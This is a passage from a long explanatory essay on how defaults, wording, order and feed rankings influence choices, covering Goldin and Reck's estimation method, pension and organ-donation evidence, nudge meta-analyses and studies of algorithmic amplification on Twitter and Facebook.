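Their method relies on people who go against the default. A customer who takes A when B is pre-selected would presumably also take A if the bank had pre-selected it. She is a consistent chooser, someone who picks the same option under every arrangement considered. In the bank's experiment, 35% of customers take A against the default on one screen, and 20% take B against the default on the other. If the bank assigned the screens at random, the two groups are alike, so 55 customers in 100 are consistent choosers. The share of them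 who prefer A is

35 / (35 + 20) ≈ 64%

The calculation needs four assumptions:

- The arrangement does not change which option people prefer.
- Which arrangement a person sees is unrelated to what she would choose under either.
- Consistent choosers prefer the option they choose.
- If a default sways people, it sways all of them in the same direction.

Goldin and Reck illustrate the first with someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what she wants, so it isn't just a different way of presenting the options. A default could also change what customers want if they took it as advice from the bank.

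The third assumption fails when every arrangement shares a fault. If both of the bank's screens hide A's fees in small print, customers may consistently choose A by mistake. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who stay out of a pension plan under any default because they give too little weight to the future.

Distrust could undermine the fourth. Suppose 10 customers in 100 suspect the bank's motives and always take the plan it has not pre-selected. The bank would count them as consistent choosers of A when B is pre-selected, and of B when A is pre-selected. If 25 customers consistently choose A and 10 consistently choose B, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer A is 71%, but the bank would estimate 64%. Goldin and Reck show that ignoring such distrustful customers always pulls the estimate towards one half.

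### The customers who follow the default

The 64% applies only to the consistent choosers. Among all customers, the share preferring A could be anywhere from 35%, if everyone who follows the default prefers B, to 80%, if they all prefer A. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 15% and 100%.

To get a single figure for x, the bank has to assume something about the preferences of the 45 customers who follow the default. If they have the same preferences as the consistent choosers, x is about 64. The table shows how much x depends on this assumption.

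| Default followers who prefer A (out of 45) | All customers who prefer A (x) | Take A but prefer B, when A is pre-selected | Take B but prefer A, when B is pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| About 29, as among consistent choosers | About 64 | About 16 | About 29 |
| 40 | 75 | 5 | 40 |

If the first row is correct but a bank assumes the second, the bank would report that pre-selecting A misled 16 in 100 customers when it actually misled 40. It would also wrongly conclude that pre-selecting B was more harmful.

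People who follow a default are likely to want different things from people who override it. Goldin and Reck point out that education or experience may affect both what people want and how easily a default sways them. People may also override a default only when they have a lot to gain. If those who prefer A care a great deal and those who prefer B hardly mind, most customers who follow the default will prefer B.

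Goldin and Reck tested the method on the company from Madrian and Shea's pension study, where automatic enrolment raised participation from 49% to 86%. On the four assumptions, 63.2% were consistent choosers, of whom 77.7% preferred to join. The estimates for the whole workforce depend on what else one assumes:

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| First three assumptions only | 35% to 100% |
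| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and default followers are no keener to join than consistent choosers | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and people override the default only if enough is at stake | 69% |
| All four, and default followers resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and default followers resemble consistent choosers in general | 78% |

The last assumption looks doubtful. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also much keener to join. But the more plausible single estimates, 69% and 75%, are fairly close, and both imply that most employees wanted the pension.

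Some evidence also suggests that the method picks up real preferences. The groups least keen to join tended to be those whose members left the company within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, so they had a sensible reason not to join.

Goldin and Reck propose another way to learn about the people a default sways: change how easily it sways them without changing what they want. Suppose the bank's form has a one-minute time limit, and the bank removes it for some customers. With more time, 70% take A when it is pre-selected and 40% take it when B is. Consistent choosers now make up 70 customers in 100 (40 who prefer A and 30 who prefer B), up from 55. Only 5 of the 15 newly consistent customers (33%) prefer A, compared with 64% of the original 55, which suggests that the people a default sways have different preferences from those it doesn't. The range for x also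 narrows, to between 40 and 70. If the 30 customers who still follow the default resemble the 15 who stopped, x is 50.

Asking customers for their reasons, which Mitchell suggested as a way to weaken framing effects, might serve the same purpose. But it might also lead them to form a preference they did not have before.

### Preferences that the arrangement creates

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, imagines Mary, whose default health plan is the cheap Bronze plan, which she prefers. In a parallel world, her default is the more expensive and comprehensive Gold plan, and she prefers that. Mary seems to have had no preference before the default created one. Her case violates Goldin and Reck's first assumption, and more data on her choices would not help. Sunstein thinks that choosing between the two defaults would require some direct assessment of her welfare.

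Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to economists' attempts to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological error. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a model they find problematic as both psychology and philosophy. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* adds that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, so "purified" preferences cannot be the standard for judging that choice.

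Goldin and Reck can partly avoid this objection. They say that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers lack preferences that matter can use only the figure for consistent choosers. The bank could then report that 64% of the customers with a settled preference want A, and that the default determined which plan the other 45 in 100 customers took. It could not report how many of those 45 took a plan they did not want, since on this view they had no preference between the two.

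The 45 probably include some people like Mary and some like the professor who loses the parking form but would like to pay less. The percentages on the two screens don't distinguish between them. A reminder a month later, with an easy way to switch, might help tell them apart, because the professor would probably switch and Mary would not. Still, some people who ignored the reminder would only be putting off the decision again.

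### Asking people which changes they welcome

If an arrangement can change what people want, researchers could ask which changes people would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose this for recommender systems in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They see promise in penalising a recommender for unnatural changes in users' preferences, but object to using a random recommender to define which changes are natural. Some users like the way a recommender changes them. A person who wants to learn to enjoy opera may need a feed that is far from random, and a comparison with a random feed would count her progress as unnatural. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone cannot distinguish such changes from manipulation.

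A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. They note that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to lose it, so researchers would have to ask people whether they want the preference to change.

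People also care how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes "preference-change preferences". The mushroom-hater might welcome cookery lessons but resent a feed that secretly tried to change his tastes.

This information would help with Bob and Diana, whose cases are identical in Carroll and colleagues' model. If Diana says in advance that she would like to become someone who exercises, and Bob says he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, a developer has a reason to treat them differently. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender can predict how an item would change users, it should ask them before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

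Even after learning whether a change is welcome, the developer still needs to find out how much of it the system caused, by comparing users of the system with people who did not use it or who used a different version.

The wording of a question about preferences can also influence the answer. Sunstein told about 200 people online that many people believe they have a self-control problem, then asked whether they had one, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that this opening is itself "a classic nudge". He would rather see how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts. According to a news report he cites, customers of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week.

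A developer could treat the wording of such questions as another arrangement. It might ask half its users whether they would like a feed to make them more interested in politics, and the other half whether they would mind. If 60% welcome the change under the first wording and 40% under the second, and the wording sways people in only one direction, then 40% would welcome it under either wording and 40% would reject it under either. The other 20% have no clear answer, because theirs depends on the wording.

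Asking for approval afterwards is even less reliable. Mary would approve of either health plan, just as Alice was satisfied with her bad diet once her assistant had eased her worries. Approval also may not last. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation and accepts whichever advice his doctor gives. Sugden points out that Thomas might agree to the operation, then read a website shortly before surgery that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept in *As Judged by Themselves* that people's own judgement may not settle life-changing decisions, because they might be happy either way.

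If people are asked beforehand, the change can't have produced their answer. However, Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice about which of one's choices should count is just another choice, made under its own conditions. For example, someone may decide in the morning that her morning choices should overrule her evening ones, but that decision is itself a morning choice. If a further choice is needed to settle whether that decision counts, there is no obvious place to stop. Franklin and colleagues do not treat meta-preferences as final either, since they think a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

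Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also try to change users' meta-preferences and so obtain their consent. They say it is unknown how easy this would be, but they describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. A developer could check whether a recommender had changed users' meta-preferences by asking new and long-standing users the same questions. But people who stay with a product may differ from new users for other reasons, so a good test would need a randomly selected group without access to the product as a baseline.

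### What an AI developer could measure

Franklin and colleagues point out that companies that can change their interfaces quickly can also study how preferences change, if they follow the ethical and legal rules for experiments on people. Suppose the bank's assistant gives every customer the same facts about both plans, but mentions A first to a random half and B first to the rest. If all four assumptions hold, the bank can estimate how many customers the order sways, what the others prefer, and how both figures vary with age or income. By giving some customers more time to decide, it can also learn about some of those the order would otherwise have swayed.

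Both replies have to contain the same facts. If only one mentions a fee, customers who read that reply may want a different plan because they know more, and the first assumption fails.

Random assignment matters just as much, and a personalised system can easily prevent it. Suppose the bank's software learns to recognise the 45 customers in 100 who follow defaults, and shows them the screen with A pre-selected and the other 55 the screen with B pre-selected. Everyone on the first screen takes A, and so do 35 of the 55 on the second. Nobody has taken B against the default, so Goldin and Reck's formula would imply that every consistent chooser prefers A, although 20 of the 55 prefer B. To avoid this error, the bank would have to switch off the personalisation for a random sample of customers.

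Even a well-run experiment will not detect an influence that all the versions share. If the assistant sounds equally enthusiastic about A whichever plan it mentions first, some customers may choose A both times because of the assistant's tone, and the bank will record them as preferring A.

The results also describe groups rather than individuals. Of the 80 customers in 100 who take A when it is pre-selected, 35 would have taken it anyway and 45 would not. The bank cannot tell from its data which group the customer who complained belongs to.

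## How far defaults, framing and order move people

The inevitability argument assumes that every arrangement influences what some people choose. Researchers have tested how defaults, wording and order affect people who choose without help from AI. They found very large effects in some cases and no detectable effect in others. A default can also strongly affect a decision but have little effect on its long-run results.

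### Joining a pension and saving for one

Automatic enrolment sharply raised participation in Madrian and Shea's study, but joining a plan does not guarantee that an employee will build up savings in it. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic contribution increases, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The changes applied only to new employees, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

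Based on contributions in the first year of employment, the policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income. When the researchers accounted for what happened later, the estimate fell to 0.6%. Employees who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

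Many employees also refused the automatic increases. An earlier study found that about 85% accepted them, but for most plans its data covered only opt-outs made before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see what happened when the increases were due, 43% accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was about 60% in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, but even at that rate, the overall effect would be far below the early estimates.

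Automatic enrolment has a large effect on whether people join a workplace savings plan soon after starting a job, but a much smaller effect on how much they save in the long run. Any claim about how far the default influences people therefore needs to specify the outcome.

### Organ donors on paper and in hospital

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from Johnson and Goldstein, who compared organ donation in European countries in 2003. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) summarises their findings. The consent rate averaged 98% in seven countries where people were donors unless they objected, and about 15% in four where they had to sign up. The two figures measure different things, because the 98% includes everyone who had never thought about donating, while the 15% had agreed to it.

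Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. If the question with no default is the baseline, the opt-in rule had much more influence, lowering agreement by 37 percentage points while the opt-out rule raised it by only 3. However, the groups were small, the decision was hypothetical, and a question with no default may itself influence people's answers.

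It is less clear that opt-out rules lead to more donated organs. *Deceased by default*, a comparison of countries, found 7.1 more kidney transplants from deceased donors per million people under opt-out systems, but no significant difference in how many kidney patients died while waiting. Countries with opt-out systems also differ from others in their hospitals and in many other ways, and the review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats opt-out rules as one factor among many.

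Following countries before and after they change the rule avoids some of this problem. Dallacker and colleagues did so for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and found no average increase in deceased donors. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept an opt-in rule. They estimated a rise of 1.21 deceased donors per million people, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 3.12. Estimates for individual countries ranged from a gain of about 5 per million in Argentina and Wales to a loss of about 3 in England, which switched during the Covid pandemic.

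The same study found that the number of living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. In surveys and experiments, people were less willing to donate while alive under an opt-out rule, partly because they thought the rule already supplied enough organs. A default can therefore influence a decision it doesn't directly concern.

Registered consent does not always lead to donation, partly because doctors usually ask the family. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that English families refuse in more than half of cases where the law presumes consent. The share of all families who agreed fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, although a government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the new law was unlikely to be the cause.

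The Netherlands asked every adult to register a decision about organ donation and recorded those who did not respond as having no objection. By January 2026, 34% had said yes, 31% had said no and 11% had left the decision to someone else. The default applied to the remaining 24%. Among potential donors in intensive care whose registration doctors had checked, the share who had registered a refusal rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The reform therefore led many people to register a decision, often a refusal.

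### Wording and ballot order

In a 1982 study, McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during the operation or soon after it, while none died during radiation treatment. When the figures were given as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as death rates. The wording swayed physicians about as much as patients.

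Other framing effects have turned out smaller than they first appeared. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease, one with a certain result and one a gamble. Of those told how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those told how many would die. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people and found an effect in the same direction but only about half as large.

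California's elections provide a good test of ballot order because the state draws the order of the alphabet by lottery for each election and rotates the candidates between districts. Ho and Imai (2008) compared the results of candidates listed first with those listed lower down in elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being first. In general elections, being first had no detectable effect for major-party candidates, though minor-party candidates did benefit. A likely explanation is that most voters in a general election already know which major party they support, so they have little reason to choose the first name on the list.

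### The dispute over the average nudge

Individual studies may mislead if researchers remember the most striking ones. A meta-analysis pools many studies to estimate an average effect, which researchers often express as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice that splits people about evenly, a d of 0.43 corresponds to a difference of roughly 21 percentage points, and a d of 0.04 to about 2.

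*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. The average effect size was d = 0.68, and for yes-or-no choices, uptake averaged 27 percentage points higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons and no significant effect in ten. In the other two, significantly fewer people took an option when it was the default.

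Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of many kinds of nudge and reported an average d of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, argued that this average was much too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Their correction cut it to 0.04. But the corrected data fit a true average of zero about as well as a small effect, so they are weaker evidence against nudging than the title may suggest.

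The correction also affected some types of nudge more than others. Maier and colleagues found fairly strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or help people follow through on a decision, for example with reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. The estimated effect was 0.12, but values from 0 to 0.43 were plausible.

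In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem by obtaining every trial run by two large US "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. In 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of published academic trials. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. The typical nudge group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government trials.

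These results provide little evidence about defaults. Most of the government trials tested letters, emails and reminders, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed a default. They note that government teams can rarely make such changes, which tend to have larger effects.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence, after adjusting for publication bias, that behavioural interventions without financial incentives effectively mitigate climate change. Others think an average effect across studies is the wrong thing to estimate. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) traced the largest effect on food choice in Mertens and colleagues' data, a d of 3.08, to a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when the staff served them bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, one of the study's researchers, replied that it involved no nudge.

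In the same data, the most negative effect on food choice came from a menu that put vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Fewer people ordered them, as the study's researchers had expected, but the meta-analysis counted the result against nudging. The direction of the effect doesn't matter to the inevitability argument, because a menu that puts people off vegetarian food influences them as much as one that attracts an equal number to it.

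Nudges can therefore influence people a lot even if their average effect is close to zero. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), Maier and colleagues' model implies that true effects vary around an average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, then ignoring direction, their average size is about 0.24 and around a quarter are smaller than 0.1.

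The bell curve may be wrong. It implies that almost half of all nudges have effects in the unexpected direction, yet 91% of the observed effects were in the expected one. Results in the unexpected direction may have gone unpublished. But Replication Index points out that the data would look much the same if such results were rare and most nudges had weak positive effects, with a few having strong ones. Either way, nudges differ so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular one.

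### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues give three explanations for default effects that overlap with Sunstein and Thaler's. Keeping the default takes less effort, people may take the default as advice, or it may become their reference point, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

Effort alone cannot explain why defaults affect choices. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, switching away from the default took a single click, yet almost twice as many people agreed to donate under the opt-out rule as under the opt-in rule. In the meta-analysis, defaults had larger effects when they worked as advice or as a reference point, although the studies also differed in other ways.

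People can reasonably read a default as advice, because it can convey the views of whoever chose it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) asked some participants to imagine choosing a default for organ donation. Those who thought people ought to donate were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants, who saw only the default, inferred from it whether the policymakers thought people ought to donate.

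People sometimes keep a default because they take it as advice, and whether this helps or misleads them depends on why the choice architect picked it. Suppose an employee knows nothing about pensions and her employer, after taking good advice, sets the default contribution at 6% of pay. If she keeps it because she trusts her employer's judgement, part of the default's influence comes from the information it gives her. She would be less informed without it, so it would be odd to treat what she would choose then as what she "really" wanted. But if a bank pre-selects plan A because it earns more from A, customers who take the pre-selection as impartial advice are mistaken.

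A bank could estimate how much of its default's effect comes from implied advice by having a computer pick the ticked plan at random for some customers and telling them so. If the notice changed the earlier results of 80% and 35% to 70% and 45%, the gap between the two defaults would shrink from 45 points to 25. The lost 20 points would probably reflect implied advice, and the remaining 25 effort or the reference point. However, the notice might also shrink the gap by making customers think harder about the decision.

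The effect of a default also depends on how much time people have to decide. Across four experiments and four pilot studies, *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that making the desired action the default had a larger advantage when time was short, and little or no advantage when people had longer.

### Small averages and opposite effects

The same default can move people in opposite directions. NYU Law Magazine's *Judging the Nudge* describes work by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, who argue that automatic enrolment has led some people to save less. Most companies set the default contribution at 3% of pay, and many workers who would have contributed more on their own stick with it. Bubb says that total retirement saving has fallen as a result. Choi and colleagues' small positive estimate suggests that saving did not fall on average at the nine firms they studied, but some employees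 there may still have saved less.

In an invented example, 40 employees in 100 would save nothing without automatic enrolment, 20 would save 3% of pay and 40 would save 6%, for an average of 3%. The company enrols everyone at 3%, and nobody changes their rate. The average is still 3%, so a researcher who compared only averages would find no effect, although 80 of the 100 employees are saving a different amount than they would have without automatic enrolment.

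This researcher could detect the effect from the spread of contributions, because they would all have moved to 3%. A yes-or-no choice has no such spread to examine. The bank's rewritten screen won over 20 customers in 100 and put off another 20, so the total saying yes did not change. To detect that effect, researchers would have to guess which customers the wording attracts and which it repels, perhaps from their age or income, and compare the results for each group.

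The premise that every arrangement influences someone is very hard to refute. When a trial finds no average effect, the arrangement may still have moved some people one way and others the opposite way, or its effect may have been too small to detect. In the typical government trial that DellaVigna and Linos studied, researchers could reliably detect only differences of 0.8 percentage points or more. A smaller effect could still matter, since half a point in an election with ten million voters is 50,000 votes.

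The studies are good evidence that defaults, wording and order can influence choices, often strongly. They do not show that every arrangement influences someone on every decision, and the ballot evidence suggests that many people with firm views choose the same option in any order. But the inevitability argument does not need so strong a premise, because a choice architect who cannot rule out influence still has to pick some arrangement.

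Applying a definition of manipulation requires knowing how large the effect is. The bank's two defaults led 80% and 35% of customers to take A, so using one result as the baseline instead of the other changes the estimate of influence by 45 percentage points. If the results had been 61% and 59%, with no sign of opposite effects in different groups, the choice of baseline would change any estimate by only 2 points. Even a gap that small would not rule out an influence that both screens share.

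## Whether a ranked feed has a neutral baseline

Recommender systems usually rank a feed's items by predicting what each user will click on, share or keep watching. Critics often say these feeds "amplify" anger or extreme views. The word implies a comparison, because a feed amplifies a post only if more people see it than would have under some other ranking. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) ask "amplified relative to what?" in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, and Carroll and colleagues raise a similar question about influence.

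Suppose 300 people see a post on a platform's ranked feed, 200 would have seen it in a feed that showed the newest posts first, and 400 would have seen it under last year's ranking. The current ranking amplified the post by 50% compared with the newest-first feed and cut its audience by 25% compared with last year's ranking.

Some definitions of amplification try to avoid comparing a feed with a baseline. Stray and colleagues quote a policy paper that defines amplification as promoting some content at the expense of more moderate views. But a screen has limited space, so showing any post leaves less room for others, and by this definition a platform amplifies nearly everything it shows. The lawyer Daphne Keller, who worked at Google until 2015, suggests in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that "amplifying" behaviour is as hard to define as "neutral" behaviour.

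### Newest first

The usual baseline is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The user chooses the accounts and the time of posting determines the order, so the platform can't favour a post because it expects people to react to it. A platform that sorts by time has a neutral aim, like the official who lists candidates alphabetically, and outsiders can easily check that it follows its rule.

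The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, would have made platforms liable for some harms caused by ranking. It exempted ways of ordering content that a reasonable user could understand, including by time, alphabetically, by number of views and at random. These methods would produce very different feeds, so being easy to understand can't be enough to make a feed the right baseline.

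The chronological feed also favours accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows a newspaper that posts 50 times a day and ten friends who each post once a day. In a chronological feed, 50 of the 60 posts (83%) come from the newspaper. In a feed that showed one post per account, the newspaper's share would be 1 in 11 (9%). If the platform's ranked feed takes 30% of its posts from the newspaper, it demotes the newspaper relative to the chronological feed and amplifies it relative to the feed with one post per account.

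*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that news outlets lost the most from the ranking, probably because they post more often than ordinary accounts. It is equally accurate to say that the ranking demoted news outlets or that chronological order promotes them. The same comparison showed that the account of Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, gained far more from the ranking than any other, which makes it an extreme exception whether or not the chronological baseline is neutral.

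Stray and colleagues add that a chronological feed has no defence against spam, and that it makes little sense for services such as YouTube, Spotify or Google News, where a list of every new item would be useless. Even on Facebook, someone has to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups the user has joined or posts her friends have commented on. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that researchers cannot base strong claims about Facebook's ranking on a chronological feed unless they specify what the feed includes. They expect that a feed of only friends' original posts would perform very differently.

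### How past rankings affect the chronological feed

Users can only choose to follow accounts they have come across, and the platform's ranking, search results and suggestions affect which ones those are. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, show how much this can matter with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. In each round, every account posted, and the software showed users the posts closest to their own interests but gave certain accounts an undeserved boost. Users followed each account they saw with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the boosted accounts appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological one.

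When the software treated everyone equally for the first 50 rounds and then applied a large boost, the boosted accounts appeared about four times as often in the ranked feed as in the chronological feed. When it applied the same boost from the start, the comparison showed no amplification, because the boosted accounts had by then gained so many followers that they were just as common in the chronological feed. When a strong early boost gave way to a weak one, the boosted accounts appeared less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, as though the software were suppressing them.

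The simulated users followed accounts at random, whereas real people follow accounts they find interesting, so the effect on a real platform may be much weaker. But the simulation shows that a chronological feed can hide the bias researchers are looking for. Lum and Lazovich suggest other measures, such as how many people see any harmful content, or how unequally a platform distributes attention between groups. These measures don't need a baseline feed, but they also don't show how much difference the ranking made.

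### The dispute over search neutrality

A similar dispute arose over search engines more than a decade earlier. In 2009 Adam Raff, a founder of the British price comparison site Foundem, called for "search neutrality", a rule that search results be comprehensive, impartial and based only on relevance. Critics such as the legal scholar James Grimmelmann replied that a search engine exists to put some sites above others. Every ranking favours some sites, and sorting pages by date or alphabetically would make a search engine useless. They argued that a regulator can't require a neutral ranking if none exists.

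The reply is that a regulator can identify unfair treatment without knowing what the fair ranking would be. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Google had placed that service prominently in its results and exempted it from the rules that pushed rival comparison sites down. The Commission had to show only that Google applied one set of rules to its rivals and another to itself, not where each site belonged. This test resembles Patten's neutrality of treatment.

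Measuring how much the rivals lost still required a baseline. The Commission pointed to sudden falls in traffic to rival sites after Google demoted them, so its baseline was Google's own earlier ranking. That ranking was not neutral either, but comparing traffic before and after the demotions was a reasonable way to measure their effect.

The reply works best when a company competes with the sites it ranks. It is less useful for a feed that favours angry posts, because the platform may rank every post by one rule, predicted engagement. Anyone who objects to that feed has to object to the rule or its effects.

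### Naming the comparison

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, propose that researchers stop looking for a neutral baseline. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as a change in how widely content spreads under one ranking compared with another, with users' behaviour held constant. They recommend that researchers name the ranking, or preferably several rankings, used for comparison, such as a chronological feed, a random selection or an earlier version of the platform's software. They also recommend that researchers define the content they are measuring, count how often people see it rather than how often they react to it, and state the period the result covers.

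Comparing a feed with several baselines shows which findings depend on the choice of baseline. If a platform's ranking spreads more angry posts than a chronological feed, a random feed and last year's ranking, a critic can say so without deciding which of the three is neutral. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, two baselines put four recommenders in the same order. But news outlets, as in the newspaper example, may gain on one comparison and lose on another, in which case the critic should report both results.

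The period matters because people adapt. Publishers change what they post, and Stray and colleagues say that users in some experiments took three to six months to adjust to a new ranking. A short experiment may therefore measure something quite different from the long-run effect.

Holding users' behaviour constant is more of a problem, because it can leave out part of a ranking's influence. A ranking may lead people to follow new accounts, which then change their views. An experiment on people can find such effects only if it lets their behaviour change. Holding behaviour constant still makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what the software contributes, since platforms control their software but not their users.

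### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, as a baseline. They measured the reach of a set of tweets, meaning the share of users who saw at least one of them, and calculated

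amplification = (reach on ranked feeds ÷ reach on chronological feeds) − 1

The study covered tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference was not statistically significant.

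Labour could cite these results as evidence that ranking favoured it or disadvantaged it. It reached more than twice as many people as it would have on chronological feeds. But its reach was about 23% lower than if ranking had amplified it as much as the Conservatives (212 ÷ 276 ≈ 0.77).

The results also depend on whether researchers measure amplification for individual politicians or for whole parties. When Huszár and colleagues measured it for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. They explain that the two measures can differ because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians in one party each reach ten people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each politician's audience. If both now reach the same 20 people, the party still reaches 20 in total, so its amplification is zero. If they reach 40 different people, the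 party's amplification is 100%.

Ranking affected even the 1%, because they followed people with ranked feeds, who passed on posts that the ranking had shown them. Huszár and colleagues think this made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the real effect. The study also measured only what people saw, not whether their views changed.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), a later comparison on Twitter, reports that tweets selected for engagement expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). These were immediate reactions to particular tweets and may not last.

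### Switching ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta on an experiment to test lasting effects around the 2020 US election. They moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and left the others on Meta's ranked feeds (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*).

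Facebook's chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, but 43% less uncivil content, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. People switched to the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, hostility between supporters of the two parties or other key attitudes.

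One possible explanation is that three months was too short. Another is that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking still affected what those friends shared. Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) lists both among the researchers' suggestions, and adds that people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Those apps have ranked feeds too. The experiment therefore compared Meta's ranking with a mixture of chronological order and other companies' rankings, rather than with no ranking.

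The ranked feed also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to make unreliable news less visible. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24%.

For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's count by 24%, the usual ranking would have contained about 78, and the gap would shrink from 41 items to 22. This estimate is rough, and the true correction may be smaller, because the changes affected only about the second half of the experiment and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues. Even so, Guess and colleagues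 had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of Facebook's ranking, which readers could easily have taken for the normal one.

### Feeds that researchers build themselves

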